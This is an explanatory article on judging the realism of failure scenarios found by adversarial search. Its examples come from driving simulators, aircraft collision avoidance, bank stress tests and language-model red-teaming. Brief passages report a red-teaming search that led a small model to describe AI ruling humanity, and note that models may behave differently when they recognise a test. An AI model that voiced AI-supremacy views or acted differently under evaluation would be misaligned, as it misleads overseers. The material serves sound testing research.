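# How to judge whether a worst-case scenario found by adversarial search is realistic

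## What adversarial search produces and what "realistic" can mean

Adversarial search tests a system by using an optimiser, or an AI agent in the same role, to look for conditions that make the system fail. Engineers use it on self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance software, and AI researchers now use it on language models. It suits systems whose serious failures are rare. A car can drive for years without meeting a combination of speed, distance and pedestrian that makes its software fail, but a search in a simulator may find it in an afternoon.

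Adversarial search nearly always finds something bad. Before paying for a redesign or holding back a release, somebody has to decide whether the same thing could happen outside the simulator. A scenario is *credible* when it is realistic enough to justify acting on it. This is hard to judge mostly because people use "realistic" for several properties, and a scenario can have some of them without the others.

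### The search loop

A *scenario* is a full description of the conditions and events that a test feeds to a system. The *system under test* is the system whose failures the search looks for, which may be one car's software or a group of AI agents that message each other. *Severity* is a number for how bad the outcome is. The search starts with a batch of scenarios, often random, and runs each one in a simulator with the system under test. It scores the severity of every outcome, keeps the worst scenarios, changes them slightly and runs the changed versions. After hundreds or thousands of runs, it returns the worst cases it has found.

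Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) formalize this search in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. An adversary picks a sequence of disturbances **x**, such as the movements of other cars or noise in a sensor. The simulator *f* turns these into a sequence of states, **s** = *f*(**x**). A safety property ψ, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian", separates acceptable sequences from failures. The simplest task, which the survey calls falsification, is to find any **x** for which *f*(**x**) violates ψ. The likelihood of **x** has no influence on the result unless the tester adds a term for it.

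In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on Autoware Mini, driving software that also runs on a research car at the University of Tartu. In one of their tests, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car, and three numbers describe the scenario: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off and the pedestrian's walking speed. The search begins with 20 such triples. A simulator plays out each one, and the score rises as the car comes closer to hitting the pedestrian. The search then swaps values between high-scoring triples, makes small random changes to the results and runs the next 20 in the simulator.

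The same loop works on a language model. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for kinds of ordinary question that make a model break written rules about its character, such as a rule against advocating AI supremacy. One model proposes a category of questions, a second writes concrete questions within that category, and the model under test answers them. A scoring model then rates how badly each answer breaks the rule, and the search uses the average rating to choose which categories to pursue. One category it found was requests, in Chinese, for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered some of these by describing a future in which AI rules humanity.

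### Why the search itself erodes realism

Suppose a simulator is wrong about one scenario in a thousand, reporting a crash where a real car would have braked in time. Random testing will hit such an error about once in a thousand runs, which will hardly affect the results. A search for severe scenarios will move toward these errors, because a false crash scores as high as a true one. If true crashes are rarer than false ones, most of what the search returns may be false, and stronger optimisation makes this worse.

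Sorokin and colleagues measured something close to this, using two simulators for each driving system. One needs less computation because it gives the car's software the exact position of every obstacle and moves the car by a simple formula. The other models sensors and physics in detail. On a mixed set of scenarios, the two gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% of the time for FrenetiX. Almost all of the agreement was on scenarios without a failure. Both simulators reported a failure in 1.7% of all scenarios, so they diverged on the failures that a search is built to find.

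They then ran the search on the low-fidelity simulator alone and checked the failures it reported in the high-fidelity one. About 1% of the search's tests were confirmed failures, compared with 27% when the same search ran on the high-fidelity simulator. In a scenario where another car cuts into the lane, the search on the low-fidelity simulator produced no confirmed failures in 3,675 tests, compared with 40% of tests on the high-fidelity simulator. These counts combine two errors, because the low-fidelity simulator can both report false failures and miss real ones, and either error misdirects the search. The high-fidelity simulator also stands in for reality here, and it has errors of its own.

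The obvious fix is to add a realism constraint, which can be a set of rules or a model trained on recorded traffic. The optimiser can then find unrealistic scenarios that the constraint still allows. Early driving methods rewarded an attacking car for getting close to the tested car. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, observed that these attackers ended up driving straight at their target without trying to avoid a collision, which human drivers rarely do. SEAL restricts the attacker to manoeuvres learned from demonstrations. When Kim and Choi (2026) compared it with other methods in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, SEAL's attackers still left the road in 19.1% of cases.

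Kim and Choi's comparison also shows how a good realism model can fail under pressure. Adv-BMT, one of the rivals, places an attacking car in contact with the target and then uses a learned traffic model to work out, backwards in time, how the attacker got there. On ordinary recorded traffic that model reconstructs past paths well, with an average error of about 0.4 metres for the best of five attempts. Given crash positions chosen at random, it sent the attacker off the road 62.3% of the time. Kim and Choi swapped the parts to find the cause. Random crash positions still gave 51.8% with their own path model, while Adv-BMT's path model fell to 19.4% once it started from crash positions that fitted the surrounding traffic. The demand for a crash had pushed the model to starting points unlike anything in its training data, where it had no basis for a sensible answer. (Kim and Choi's complete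 method did best, at 10.2%, in a contest they designed.)

In language models, the equivalent of the car on the pavement is a prompt that nobody would write. Rahn and colleagues point out that methods that optimise individual prompts find strings that real users are unlikely to produce. They therefore let the optimiser change only the category, and a model trained on public logs of real use writes the questions. This solves that problem but leaves others. A category can itself be a strange combination, and the scoring model can mistake a harmless answer for a violation, so a search for high scores will also find the scoring model's mistakes. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, saw a related effect in Petri, a tool that uses one language model to audit another. The conversations that drew out the most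 worrying behaviour were far less realistic than audits refined for realism, but they were also three to five times longer than standard audits, which may explain part of the gap.

Tightening the constraint also has a drawback. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a recurring tension in driving research, where optimising for attack alone produces unrealistic behaviour and strict realism limits weaken the attack. A search that can only propose what is already in the records will find little that is new. Some judgement of the output after the search is therefore unavoidable.

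### Five questions inside one word

That judgement easily goes wrong when one word covers several properties. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls for "valid" scenarios, meaning ones that are both physically plausible and able to occur in practice. Kim and Choi group three measures under "plausibility": how often the attacker leaves the road, and how closely its speeds and its accelerations match recorded traffic. In their results, Adv-BMT matched recorded speeds better than any other method, but its attackers also left the road most often. Anyone who looked only at speeds would have called it the most realistic method.

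One test of realism is whether the scenario could physically happen, which rules out a lorry stopping instantly from motorway speed or a reply arriving before its question. *Challenger*, a system by Xu, Li and colleagues that generates dangerous driving videos, passes every attacking path through a model of steering and acceleration fitted to the vehicle's size, so that the test includes only paths the vehicle could drive. This check is useful but excludes little, because even very unlikely events, such as four tyres bursting at the same moment on a dry road, are physically possible.

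*Plausibility*, in the strict sense, is how probable a scenario is in the world. It is a matter of degree, and judging it requires some account of how often events happen.

A scenario has *naturalness* if it looks like records of real events or real use. People often treat naturalness as a stand-in for plausibility, but a scenario can have one without the other. A made-up email reporting that a whole warehouse has vanished may read just like a genuine one, and the genuine log of a freak outage may look like nonsense. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for language models, had human raters score its scenarios separately for likelihood in real use and for whether the exchange feels realistic. Its reported "Overall Realism" of 4.10 out of 5 averages those two scores with scores for clarity, importance and whether the scenario tests the behaviour it claims to test,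 so a scenario could do well on that average by being clear and important.

Even when a scenario is ordinary, the real system may not respond to it as the simulated one did. Roboticists call this difference the simulation reality gap, and *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, gives it as part of the reason why faults found in simulation are often unlikely in the field, and why field use uncovers faults that extensive simulation missed. In Challenger, the rest of the scene unfolds in the same way whatever the tested software decides, so a collision means that a planned path crossed another object, and the software had no chance to correct itself a second later. For one of the four driving models that Xu and colleagues tested, the rate of such collisions rose from 0.26% on ordinary scenes to 7.05% on the adversarial ones, but it is unknown how much of that increase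 would remain if the scene reacted. Audits of language models have a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Some methods keep only failures that the system could have avoided. Xu and colleagues discard any scene that the tested car could not have passed safely by following the path it took in the original recording. *SPHINX* (2026), another driving method, drops scenarios in which a crash is certain whatever the car does, because such a crash reveals no flaw in the car. That is a good reason if the purpose is to find flaws, but it has nothing to do with how probable the crash is. Drivers quite often run into the back of cars waiting at traffic lights, and the waiting car can do nothing about it. Anyone estimating how much harm to expect should keep those cases in.

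### Two shocks and a reference distribution

An invented example will help compare answers to these questions. A retailer gives each of its shops and warehouses an AI agent that orders stock from the others by message. A surge in customer demand, *x*, and a delay in messages, *y*, can disturb these agents. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average day, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how far days stray from the average. So *x* = 3 means very high demand, but not three times the normal amount, and a negative *y* means that messages travel faster than usual. The two shocks have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Busy days tend to be slow-message days, perhaps because the extra orders clog the message queue, but there are plenty of exceptions.

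The search returns two scenarios that end with warehouses full of unwanted goods. In scenario A, at (3, 3), demand surges while messages are slow, and the agents reorder goods that are already on their way. In scenario B, at (3, −3), demand surges while messages are fast, and the agents keep raising their orders in response to each other before any employee notices. Demand and message delay are each as far from their averages in A as in B. In the company's logs, messages tend to be slower when demand is higher, which matches A but not B. The logs cover only ordinary days and contain neither kind of failure.

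Demand and delay can take any value on a continuous scale, so the probability of hitting scenario A's exact point, (3, 3), is zero, as it is for every other exact point. Statisticians therefore work with *probability density*. Just as multiplying population density by a small area gives the number of people there, multiplying the probability density at a point by the size of a small region around it gives approximately the probability of landing in that region. A density is not itself a probability. It can be larger than 1, and its value changes with the units, so a single density means little in isolation. The ratio of two densities under the same distribution and in the same units shows how much more often outcomes fall near one point than near the other.

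The *reference distribution* is the whole map, which assigns a density to every possible scenario. For two shocks like these, a common choice is the two-dimensional bell curve. It looks like a hill that peaks at the average day, (0, 0), with a long ridge running toward the corners where both shocks are high or both are low. Corso and colleagues write the reference distribution as *p*(**x**) and note that testers can build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. A tester who has this distribution can search for the most likely failure instead of any failure.

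The choice of reference distribution is easy to overlook and can decide whether a scenario looks realistic. If the retailer takes it from quiet weeks in spring, a surge of three standard deviations will look almost impossible, though the same number of customers might be normal in December. A reference distribution for message delays is harder to choose, because the delays depend partly on how many messages the agents send. Logs from when people placed the orders come from a different system than the one in which the search found the failure.

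## Distance from conditions already observed

A tester can measure how far a scenario is from ordinary conditions using only records of ordinary operation, even if those records contain no failures. For example, the tester can use the retailer's logs to measure how far scenarios A and B are from the recorded days.

### Standard deviations corrected for correlation

Looking at one shock at a time cannot separate A from B. The *Mahalanobis distance* can, because it counts standard deviations but corrects for the way conditions usually move together. For a scenario with conditions **r**, it is

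D(**r**) = √[(**r** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**r** − **μ**)]

Here **μ** holds the averages, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each condition varies and how closely each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, **Σ**⁻¹, shrinks movements in directions where the records vary a lot and stretches movements in directions where they hardly vary. With a single condition, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With two conditions measured in standard deviations and a correlation of ρ, it becomes

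D = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)]

For scenario A, at (3, 3) with ρ = 0.6, the numerator is 9 − 10.8 + 9 = 7.2. Dividing by 0.64 gives 11.25, and taking the square root gives a distance of 3.35. For scenario B, at (3, −3), the middle term changes sign, so the numerator is 28.8. Dividing by 0.64 gives 45, and the distance is 6.71, exactly twice that of A.

The gap between the two shocks, x − y, explains the difference. Because the shocks are correlated, the gap is usually small, with a standard deviation of 0.89. In B the gap is 6, or 6.7 standard deviations. A has no gap and is unusual only because both shocks are large.

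### Searching inside a fixed radius

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) uses this distance to limit an adversarial search for bank stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose under adverse economic conditions. It measures a scenario's plausibility by its Mahalanobis distance, with a larger distance meaning a less plausible scenario. The search looks for the largest expected loss among all scenarios within a maximum radius *k*. Raising *k* brings in more severe and less plausible scenarios, and its value has to be chosen separately.

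In one example, a bank has lent the equivalent of a million euros in Swiss francs and expects a profit of about 16,000 euros. A risk manager might test the loans against a 3% fall in GDP, which lies at a distance of 5.42 from normal conditions. For the lower-rated borrowers, the expected profit falls only to 15,950 euros. The search found another scenario at the same distance with an expected loss of 98,101 euros, more than the 8% of the portfolio that regulators required the bank to hold as capital. The exchange rate accounts for most of the damage in scenarios of this kind. A tester who picks a scenario by hand may therefore miss a much more harmful one that is equally far from normal.

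Earlier methods fixed a probability instead of a radius. They searched the ellipse-shaped region around the average that contains, say, 95% of the probability. Breuer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two risk managers who apply this method, at the same probability, to the same bonds in ten currencies. One splits each interest-rate curve into seven maturities and has 150 factors. The other splits it into fifteen and has 310. The second manager reports a worst loss 1.4 times as high.

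Adding factors that do not affect the loss can still make the worst case more severe, because each extra factor adds a little distance to every ordinary day and the search region has to grow to keep 95% of the days inside. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the region's radius is 2.4 with two factors, 13.4 with 150 and 18.8 with 310, so going from 150 to 310 factors makes the radius 1.4 times as large. A fixed radius avoids this problem, because the search then gains nothing by moving a factor that does not affect the loss.

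A fixed radius is still hard to interpret when there are many factors. The average squared distance of real records equals the number of factors, so a typical day lies about 1.4 from the average with two factors and about 17.6 with 310. A radius of 6, the largest that Breuer and colleagues tabulate for their four-factor example, would exclude nearly every real day in a 310-factor model. Distances are comparable only between scenarios that use the same factors.

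Most tests change only a few conditions, but the values of the others also affect the distance. A tester could hold the others at their last recorded values or at their averages. Breuer and colleagues proved that the most plausible choice is the *conditional expected value*, meaning the average value on days when the changed conditions have the values in the scenario. Letting the other conditions vary as they would on such days does equally well by their measure, but takes more computation. The proof assumes an elliptical distribution, such as the bell curve, in which equally likely points form ellipses around the average.

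Suppose the retailer wants to test only a demand surge of three standard deviations, not message delay. If delay stays at its average, the scenario is (3, 0) and its distance is 3.75, which is farther out than scenario A, where messages are very slow. If delay is set to its expected value given that surge, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, the distance falls to 3.00. Engineers often leave every setting they are not testing at its default, which can make a scenario less plausible than they intended when conditions are correlated.

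### Turning a distance into a probability

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, checks every year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession, and describes its scenarios as severe but plausible. In *Severe but plausible*, Gavell, Kulasekaran and Kritzman (2022) tested that description on the scenarios from the Covid-19 crisis, using the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each one was compared with past data. Under the conventional assumption that the data follow a bell curve, the scenarios were "not even remotely plausible".

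Gavell and colleagues then replaced the bell curve with a distribution based on historical data, and the same scenarios looked more plausible. Adding the Covid-19 period to the history made them look even more plausible. These results show how much the judgment of plausibility depended on the bell curve and the choice of years, but they do not show that the Federal Reserve chose its scenarios well.

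The table below shows the same effect for scenarios A and B. It gives the share of days at least as far from the average as each scenario, with the averages, spreads and correlation unchanged. The t-distribution, a standard alternative to the bell curve, has fat tails, which means that extreme values are more common.

| Assumed distribution | Beyond A (3.35) | Beyond B (6.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 day in 277 | 1 day in 5.9 billion |
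| t-distribution, four degrees of freedom | 1 day in 44 | 1 day in 552 |
| Upper limit for any distribution | 1 day in 5.6 | 1 day in 22.5 |

B remains rarer than A in every row, so the ranking holds here. Whether B is worth acting on depends on the row, and a few hundred ordinary days cannot show which row is right, because the rows differ most where there are no data. Fat tails are common in practice. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, fitted distributions to almost twelve years of daily exchange rates, and the one for the Canadian dollar in their first portfolio is close to a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Under a bell curve, the 3% fall in GDP that Breuer and colleagues placed at 5.42 standard deviations would happen less than once in 30 million years, but euro-area GDP fell by more than 4% in 2009.

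In *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) avoid assuming that shocks follow an elliptical distribution, such as the bell curve. They draw shocks to a few main factors directly from history, then fill in the rest using separate models of how markets move together in extreme conditions. So the scenarios still start from shocks that have happened.

Gavell and colleagues also tried changing the scenarios as little as possible until they were marginally plausible under a bell curve. *Enhanced Scenario Analysis* (Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues, 2019) had introduced a procedure of this kind, which adjusts scenarios to match probabilities that an analyst sets in advance. In an adversarial test, the adjusted scenario may no longer cause the failure. The smallest change that brings B to the same distance as A halves both shocks, to (1.5, −1.5), and the retailer's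 agents may cope with those conditions. The tester therefore has to run the new scenario before claiming that a plausible version of B causes a failure.

### Distance to the nearest record

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scenario is from a single centre. When the records form several clumps or a curved band, a tester can instead measure the distance from the scenario to the most similar record, but it is hard to know how small that distance should be.

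Laughter (2026) faced this problem in *SevDiff* with a generator of near-collisions between two cars. The user requests a time to collision, the number of seconds before impact if neither car changes speed. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into something like its training data, then produces 12 numbers that describe the encounter, such as the average speeds and the smallest gap. Laughter trained the model on 468 real encounters from one stretch of expressway in Nanjing.

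Laughter put the 12 numbers on a common scale and measured the distance between every pair of real encounters. The median distance across the 109,278 pairs was 4.153. One generated encounter, with a requested time of 3.0 seconds, was 1.294 from its nearest real match, closer than 98.5% of the real pairs. A more dangerous one, with a requested time of 1.0 second, was 3.258 from its nearest match, closer than 71% of the real pairs. Laughter describes that distance as "solidly within the normal range".

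The distance of 3.258 is below the median, so it cannot be at the 71st percentile in the usual sense. The 71% must be the share of real pairs that are farther apart, which puts 3.258 at the 29th percentile. Reporting it as the 71st makes the match look worse than it is.

The choice of yardstick has the opposite effect, and a larger one. Each generated encounter is measured against its best match among 468 candidates, while the real encounters are paired arbitrarily. This is like comparing the distance from a house to its nearest neighbour with the distance between two random addresses in the same county. By that standard, even a remote farm would seem to have close neighbours.

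Laughter's data show the size of the effect. Since 29% of real pairs are closer than 3.258, an average real encounter has about 135 of the other 467 within that distance, while the generated encounter has none. At a distance of 1.294, an average real encounter has about seven closer neighbours, and the generated one has none. Laughter also compared each example with real encounters of similar severity. This is a better reference group, but the comparison has the same flaw. Among the 19 real encounters near one second, an average one has about five others at least as close to it as the generated encounter is to its match.

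These averages do not prove that the generated encounters are unusual. Real encounters in crowded parts of the data push the averages up, and some real near-collisions may be just as isolated. A fair test would compare the generated encounter's distance from its nearest real neighbour with the same distance for each real encounter. Laughter does not report this test, and the published comparison covers only two generated encounters.

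Even a fair version would have flaws. A generator could score perfectly by copying its training data, or produce a record that is close to a real one but impossible. Of 1,000 encounters that Laughter generated, 3.5% had a negative gap between the cars, and 5.4% had an average danger higher than their maximum.

### Comparing whole sets

Copying is easier to detect in a large set of generated scenarios. de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, built a score for this on the Wasserstein distance. If two sets of scenarios are two piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth has to move and how far. They split their recorded scenarios into a training set T, which the generator learns from, and a held-out set H, which it never sees. For a generated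 set G, the score is

score = W(H, G) + β × [W(H, G) − W(T, G)]

where W is the Wasserstein distance and a lower score is better. The bracket is a penalty for overfitting. If the generated scenarios are much closer to the training set than to the held-out set, the generator has learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern.

De Gelder and colleagues tried this on 1,150 recorded cases of a car braking ahead of another. Scenarios copied straight from the training set had about the same low Wasserstein distance to the held-out cases as scenarios from their best generator. With the penalty for copying added, the copied set scored 0.967 and the generator 0.843. To check the score, they invented a distribution and drew a very large sample from it to estimate the true distance. Adding the penalty at its best weight raised the correlation between score and true distance from 0.974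 to 0.992 for braking, and from 0.824 to 0.987 for cars cutting into a lane. The best weights were 0.21 and 0.27, and they settled on 0.25 without knowing why that value works.

This score is useful for checking a generator that will supply a reference distribution, but it cannot show that an individual scenario is realistic. In a set of 10,000 scenarios, an implausible one that lies 100 units from everything else adds only about 0.01 to the Wasserstein distance, because it carries one ten-thousandth of the weight. Scenarios found by adversarial search should also score badly as a set, because they are selected for severity, unlike real traffic.

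In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi got opposite answers from two comparisons of the same data. They used 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset that includes scenarios found by search. They also used 282 real collisions that companies testing self-driving cars had reported in California. They described each collision by weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type.

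Of the simulated collisions, 49% happened in rain and 10% involved pedestrians, compared with 5% and 0.4% of the real ones. The high share in rain mostly reflects the choice to simulate clear and rainy weather about equally often. It has no bearing on whether a particular rainy collision could happen.

Song and colleagues then removed duplicates, which left 24 distinct simulated collisions and 40 distinct real ones, and measured the distances between them. Seventeen of the 24 simulated collisions exactly matched a real one. The average distance from a simulated collision to its nearest real one was 0.17, compared with 0.68 from a real collision to the nearest other real one. They concluded that the simulated collisions were similar to real ones.

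This measures the distance from each real case to its nearest real neighbour, a baseline that Laughter's test lacked. Removing duplicates distorts that baseline, however, because no real collision can then exactly match another. The 282 real collisions share 40 combinations, so at least 243 of them had an exact match before the duplicates were removed. With the duplicates restored, the average distance between real neighbours would also be close to zero.

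DeepScenario used two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, and its collisions fell into six types. The road surface followed from the weather and the road condition never varied, so the design allowed only 24 combinations (2 × 2 × 6), and the simulated set contains all of them. Any other set that filled the same 24 combinations would have had the same distances, however unrealistically its cars drove. Song and colleagues recognise that the attributes are too few, and recommend adding the vehicles' movements and relative positions.

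### Features, regimes and the past

Leaving out a condition can never increase the Mahalanobis distance. If the retailer ignores message delay, scenario B becomes a plain demand surge at a distance of 3, without the condition that made it strange. The two numbers in this example also leave out everything the agents write to each other. If a failure depends on an odd message as well as a busy day, its true distance from normal operation is larger than the calculated one. Adding conditions helps until there are too few records to estimate how they vary together. For that reason, De Gelder and colleagues reduced 53 numbers per braking scenario to four.

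The distance also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose message delays follow a log-normal distribution with an average of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. A delay of 8 seconds is six standard deviations from the average, but only 3.2 if the tester measures the logarithm of the delay instead. Breuer showed in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* that the worst loss inside a region of point scenarios depends on such choices, and that the dependence goes away if each scenario is a probability distribution instead of a point.

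A single average and a single correlation can also hide that a system behaves in more than one way. Zhou and Nolde found this in a bank's holdings of five currencies. For most of the period, the holdings tended to lose value when the exchange rate for the Canadian dollar rose, but in the winter of 2015–16 and again from March 2020, they tended to lose value when it fell. Zhou and Nolde split the days into two groups and looked for stress scenarios in each separately.

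The retailer could have the same problem if it rents extra servers on sale days, so that messages get faster as demand rises and the correlation on those days is −0.6 instead of 0.6. Compared with other sale days, B would then be at a distance of 3.35 and A at 6.71, the reverse of the original result. If one day in twenty is a sale day, pooling all the days gives a correlation of 0.54 and a distance of 6.3 for B, so B would wrongly appear remote on every day of the year.

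All these measures favour what has already happened. In banking, this can become an argument against severe tests altogether, as in *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve’s 2026 Global Market Shock* (2025) by SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, which would benefit from milder tests. SIFMA found that eight of the market shocks in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenarios generally exceeded the 99th percentile of past values. It also found that the past shocks closest in size fell on scattered dates, and concluded that it was implausible to assume they would all happen together.

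However, SIFMA itself says the Federal Reserve defines a severe shock as one between the 99th percentile and the historical extreme, so the scenarios are meant to be that rare. The scattered dates are also weak evidence. If shares and bonds both fell sharply in two crises, the closest match in size for shares could come from one crisis and the closest match for bonds from the other, even though they fell together both times.

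Generators trained on records have the same bias. De Gelder and colleagues warn that if the data contain no emergency braking or reckless lane changes, their method is unlikely to produce any, even when a tester samples more of the dangerous cases. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, 61 of the simulated collisions involved a pedestrian in the rain, and none of the 282 real ones did. But only 14 of the real collisions happened in rain, far too few to suggest that self-driving cars do not hit pedestrians in wet weather.

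## Likelihood of a scenario under a fitted or generative model

The Mahalanobis distance suits a scenario that consists of a few numbers. For long sequences of events, such as a minute of flying or a day of messages between agents, the average of many sequences may not resemble any of them. A tester can instead fit a probability distribution to the records, use it as the reference distribution and calculate the density it gives to the scenario, which is the scenario's *likelihood* under the model.

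### From a distance to a ratio

For the retailer's two shocks, likelihood and distance carry the same information as long as a bell curve describes the days. The density is then proportional to exp(−D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance. D² is 11.25 for scenario A and 45 for scenario B, so

density of B / density of A = exp(−(45 − 11.25) / 2) = exp(−16.875) ≈ 0.000000047

Under the model, B is about one 20-millionth as likely as A, so for every 20 million days that fall close to A, about one would fall equally close to B on average.

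That figure depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. Under the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, B is about 1/45 as likely as A, which changes the ratio by a factor of almost half a million.

### Adaptive stress testing

Most adversarial searches either ignore likelihood or use it only to filter the scenarios they have found. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) includes it in the score that the search maximises. The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The search varied the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed to find near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A statistical model built from radar data on the whole US airspace gave the probability density of each manoeuvre.

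An adversarial agent chooses the disturbances second by second. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability density, which is usually negative, to the agent's score. The agent gets a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a failure, and otherwise loses points equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

In an invented example, an encounter has three steps. One pilot makes a fairly ordinary turn with a density of 0.2, and the score falls to ln 0.2 = −1.6. A steep descent with a density of 0.05 lowers the score by 3.0 to −4.6, and a second turn with a density of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3 to −6.9. The aircraft then come too close, but the bonus is zero, so the score stays at −6.9. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so the same score comes from 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001 and ln 0.001 = −6.9.

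If every command had a density of 0.3, the encounter would lose only 3.6 points for its commands. But if the aircraft then passed 400 feet apart, its total score would be −403.6. The agent therefore learns to cause a failure first and then to look for more probable ways of causing it. This order holds only if the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, because otherwise a likely near miss can outscore an unlikely failure.

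The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure, provided that the models of everyone in the scenario are accurate and the search does not get stuck in a local optimum. The second condition is hard to check. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search that Lee and colleagues used, so a tree search can miss the most likely one. The bound also applies only to single paths, and many rarer paths may together be more probable than the most likely one.

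Lee and colleagues reported the density of each encounter, so the densities can be compared with their engineering judgement. In one encounter, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. They called this combination operationally very unlikely, but the encounter's density, 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, was 12 times that of an encounter they did not describe this way. Another encounter that they considered very rare had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, trillions of times higher than either.

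This is partly because these densities are not comparable. The simulator advances one second at a time, so the density of a 48-second encounter is a product of more terms than that of a 36-second one. The densities also leave out how the aircraft reached their starting positions. Lee and colleagues remark about one near collision that it is unclear whether aircraft could generally get into that position.

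The search also exposed errors in the pilot model. In some failures, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated toward another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such cases even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that makes such blunders less likely, and the simulator left out the alert's effect.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a scenario look too improbable. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, apart from what the simulator's current state explains. Suppose the retailer's message system has a 1% chance of being down in any given hour. If hours are independent, the probability that it is down for five particular hours in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If an outage has a 90% chance of lasting another hour once it starts, the probability is about 1 in 150. A tester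 who leaves out this persistence will wrongly dismiss an ordinary outage as extremely unlikely.

### Learned models of traffic

Traffic is harder to describe than two aircraft, because every driver reacts to the others and to the road. Driving researchers therefore use a generative prior, a reference distribution that a neural network learns from recorded traffic. An early example is STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021). Its network compresses each vehicle's next few seconds of movement into a short list of numbers, and these lists form the *latent space*. The network uses each vehicle's recent movement and the map to produce a bell curve over its latent numbers, and a second part of the network turns the numbers back into a path.

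STRIVE starts from a real recorded scene and changes the latent numbers rather than editing the paths directly. It rewards getting close to the tested car and penalises latent numbers that are improbable under the bell curve. It also penalises moving far from the original scene, hitting other vehicles and leaving the road.

Rempe and colleagues reduce the likelihood penalty to almost nothing for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the tested car. The recorded traffic contained no collisions, and they found it difficult to make any vehicle collide under a strong penalty. The prior therefore keeps the surrounding traffic ordinary but has little direct effect on the attacking vehicle, although the network still has to generate that vehicle's path.

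Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that had no learned traffic model and moved one chosen attacker using a simple formula for steering and acceleration. They counted only scenes in which both methods caused a crash.

| Measure of the attacker's driving | STRIVE | Search without the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration (m/s²) | 0.98 | 2.00 |
| Collisions with non-drivable areas | 10.8% | 16.5% |
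| Distance to the nearest recorded path (m) | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is likelier) | 323.4 | 962.9 |

The last row favours STRIVE because it comes from the same network that STRIVE searches. If these are natural logarithms, the gap would make STRIVE's attackers about 10²⁷⁷ times as likely as those from the other methods. No amount of recorded traffic could confirm that ratio, so it is safer to use the row only as a ranking. The first three rows, which do not depend on the network's likelihood, show a real but moderate gain.

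Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, apply likelihood to the behaviour model itself. They take a network that predicts how a vehicle will move and adjust its weights until the predicted path hits another car. The weights must stay within a distance *r* of their trained values and cannot move in the directions that would most quickly worsen the fit to the training data. The method produced 505 collisions, including one in which a car makes too wide a right turn and hits vehicles waiting in the oncoming lane.

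The weak point is how they chose the limit *r*. They adjusted it by eye on ten scenes until each one contained a mild collision. This sets the limit at whatever it takes to produce a crash, so staying within it is poor evidence that the crash is realistic. A small change to a network's weights can also change its output a great deal. In their main results, they sort the crashes by speed and angle but don't measure realism separately.

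More recent methods use stronger traffic models. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoregressive model, which generates traffic one step at a time, much as a language model generates text. Each step is one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Twice a second, the search takes the model's 20 most probable combinations for the attacking car and picks the one that brings it closest to the tested car, provided that a crash remains avoidable.

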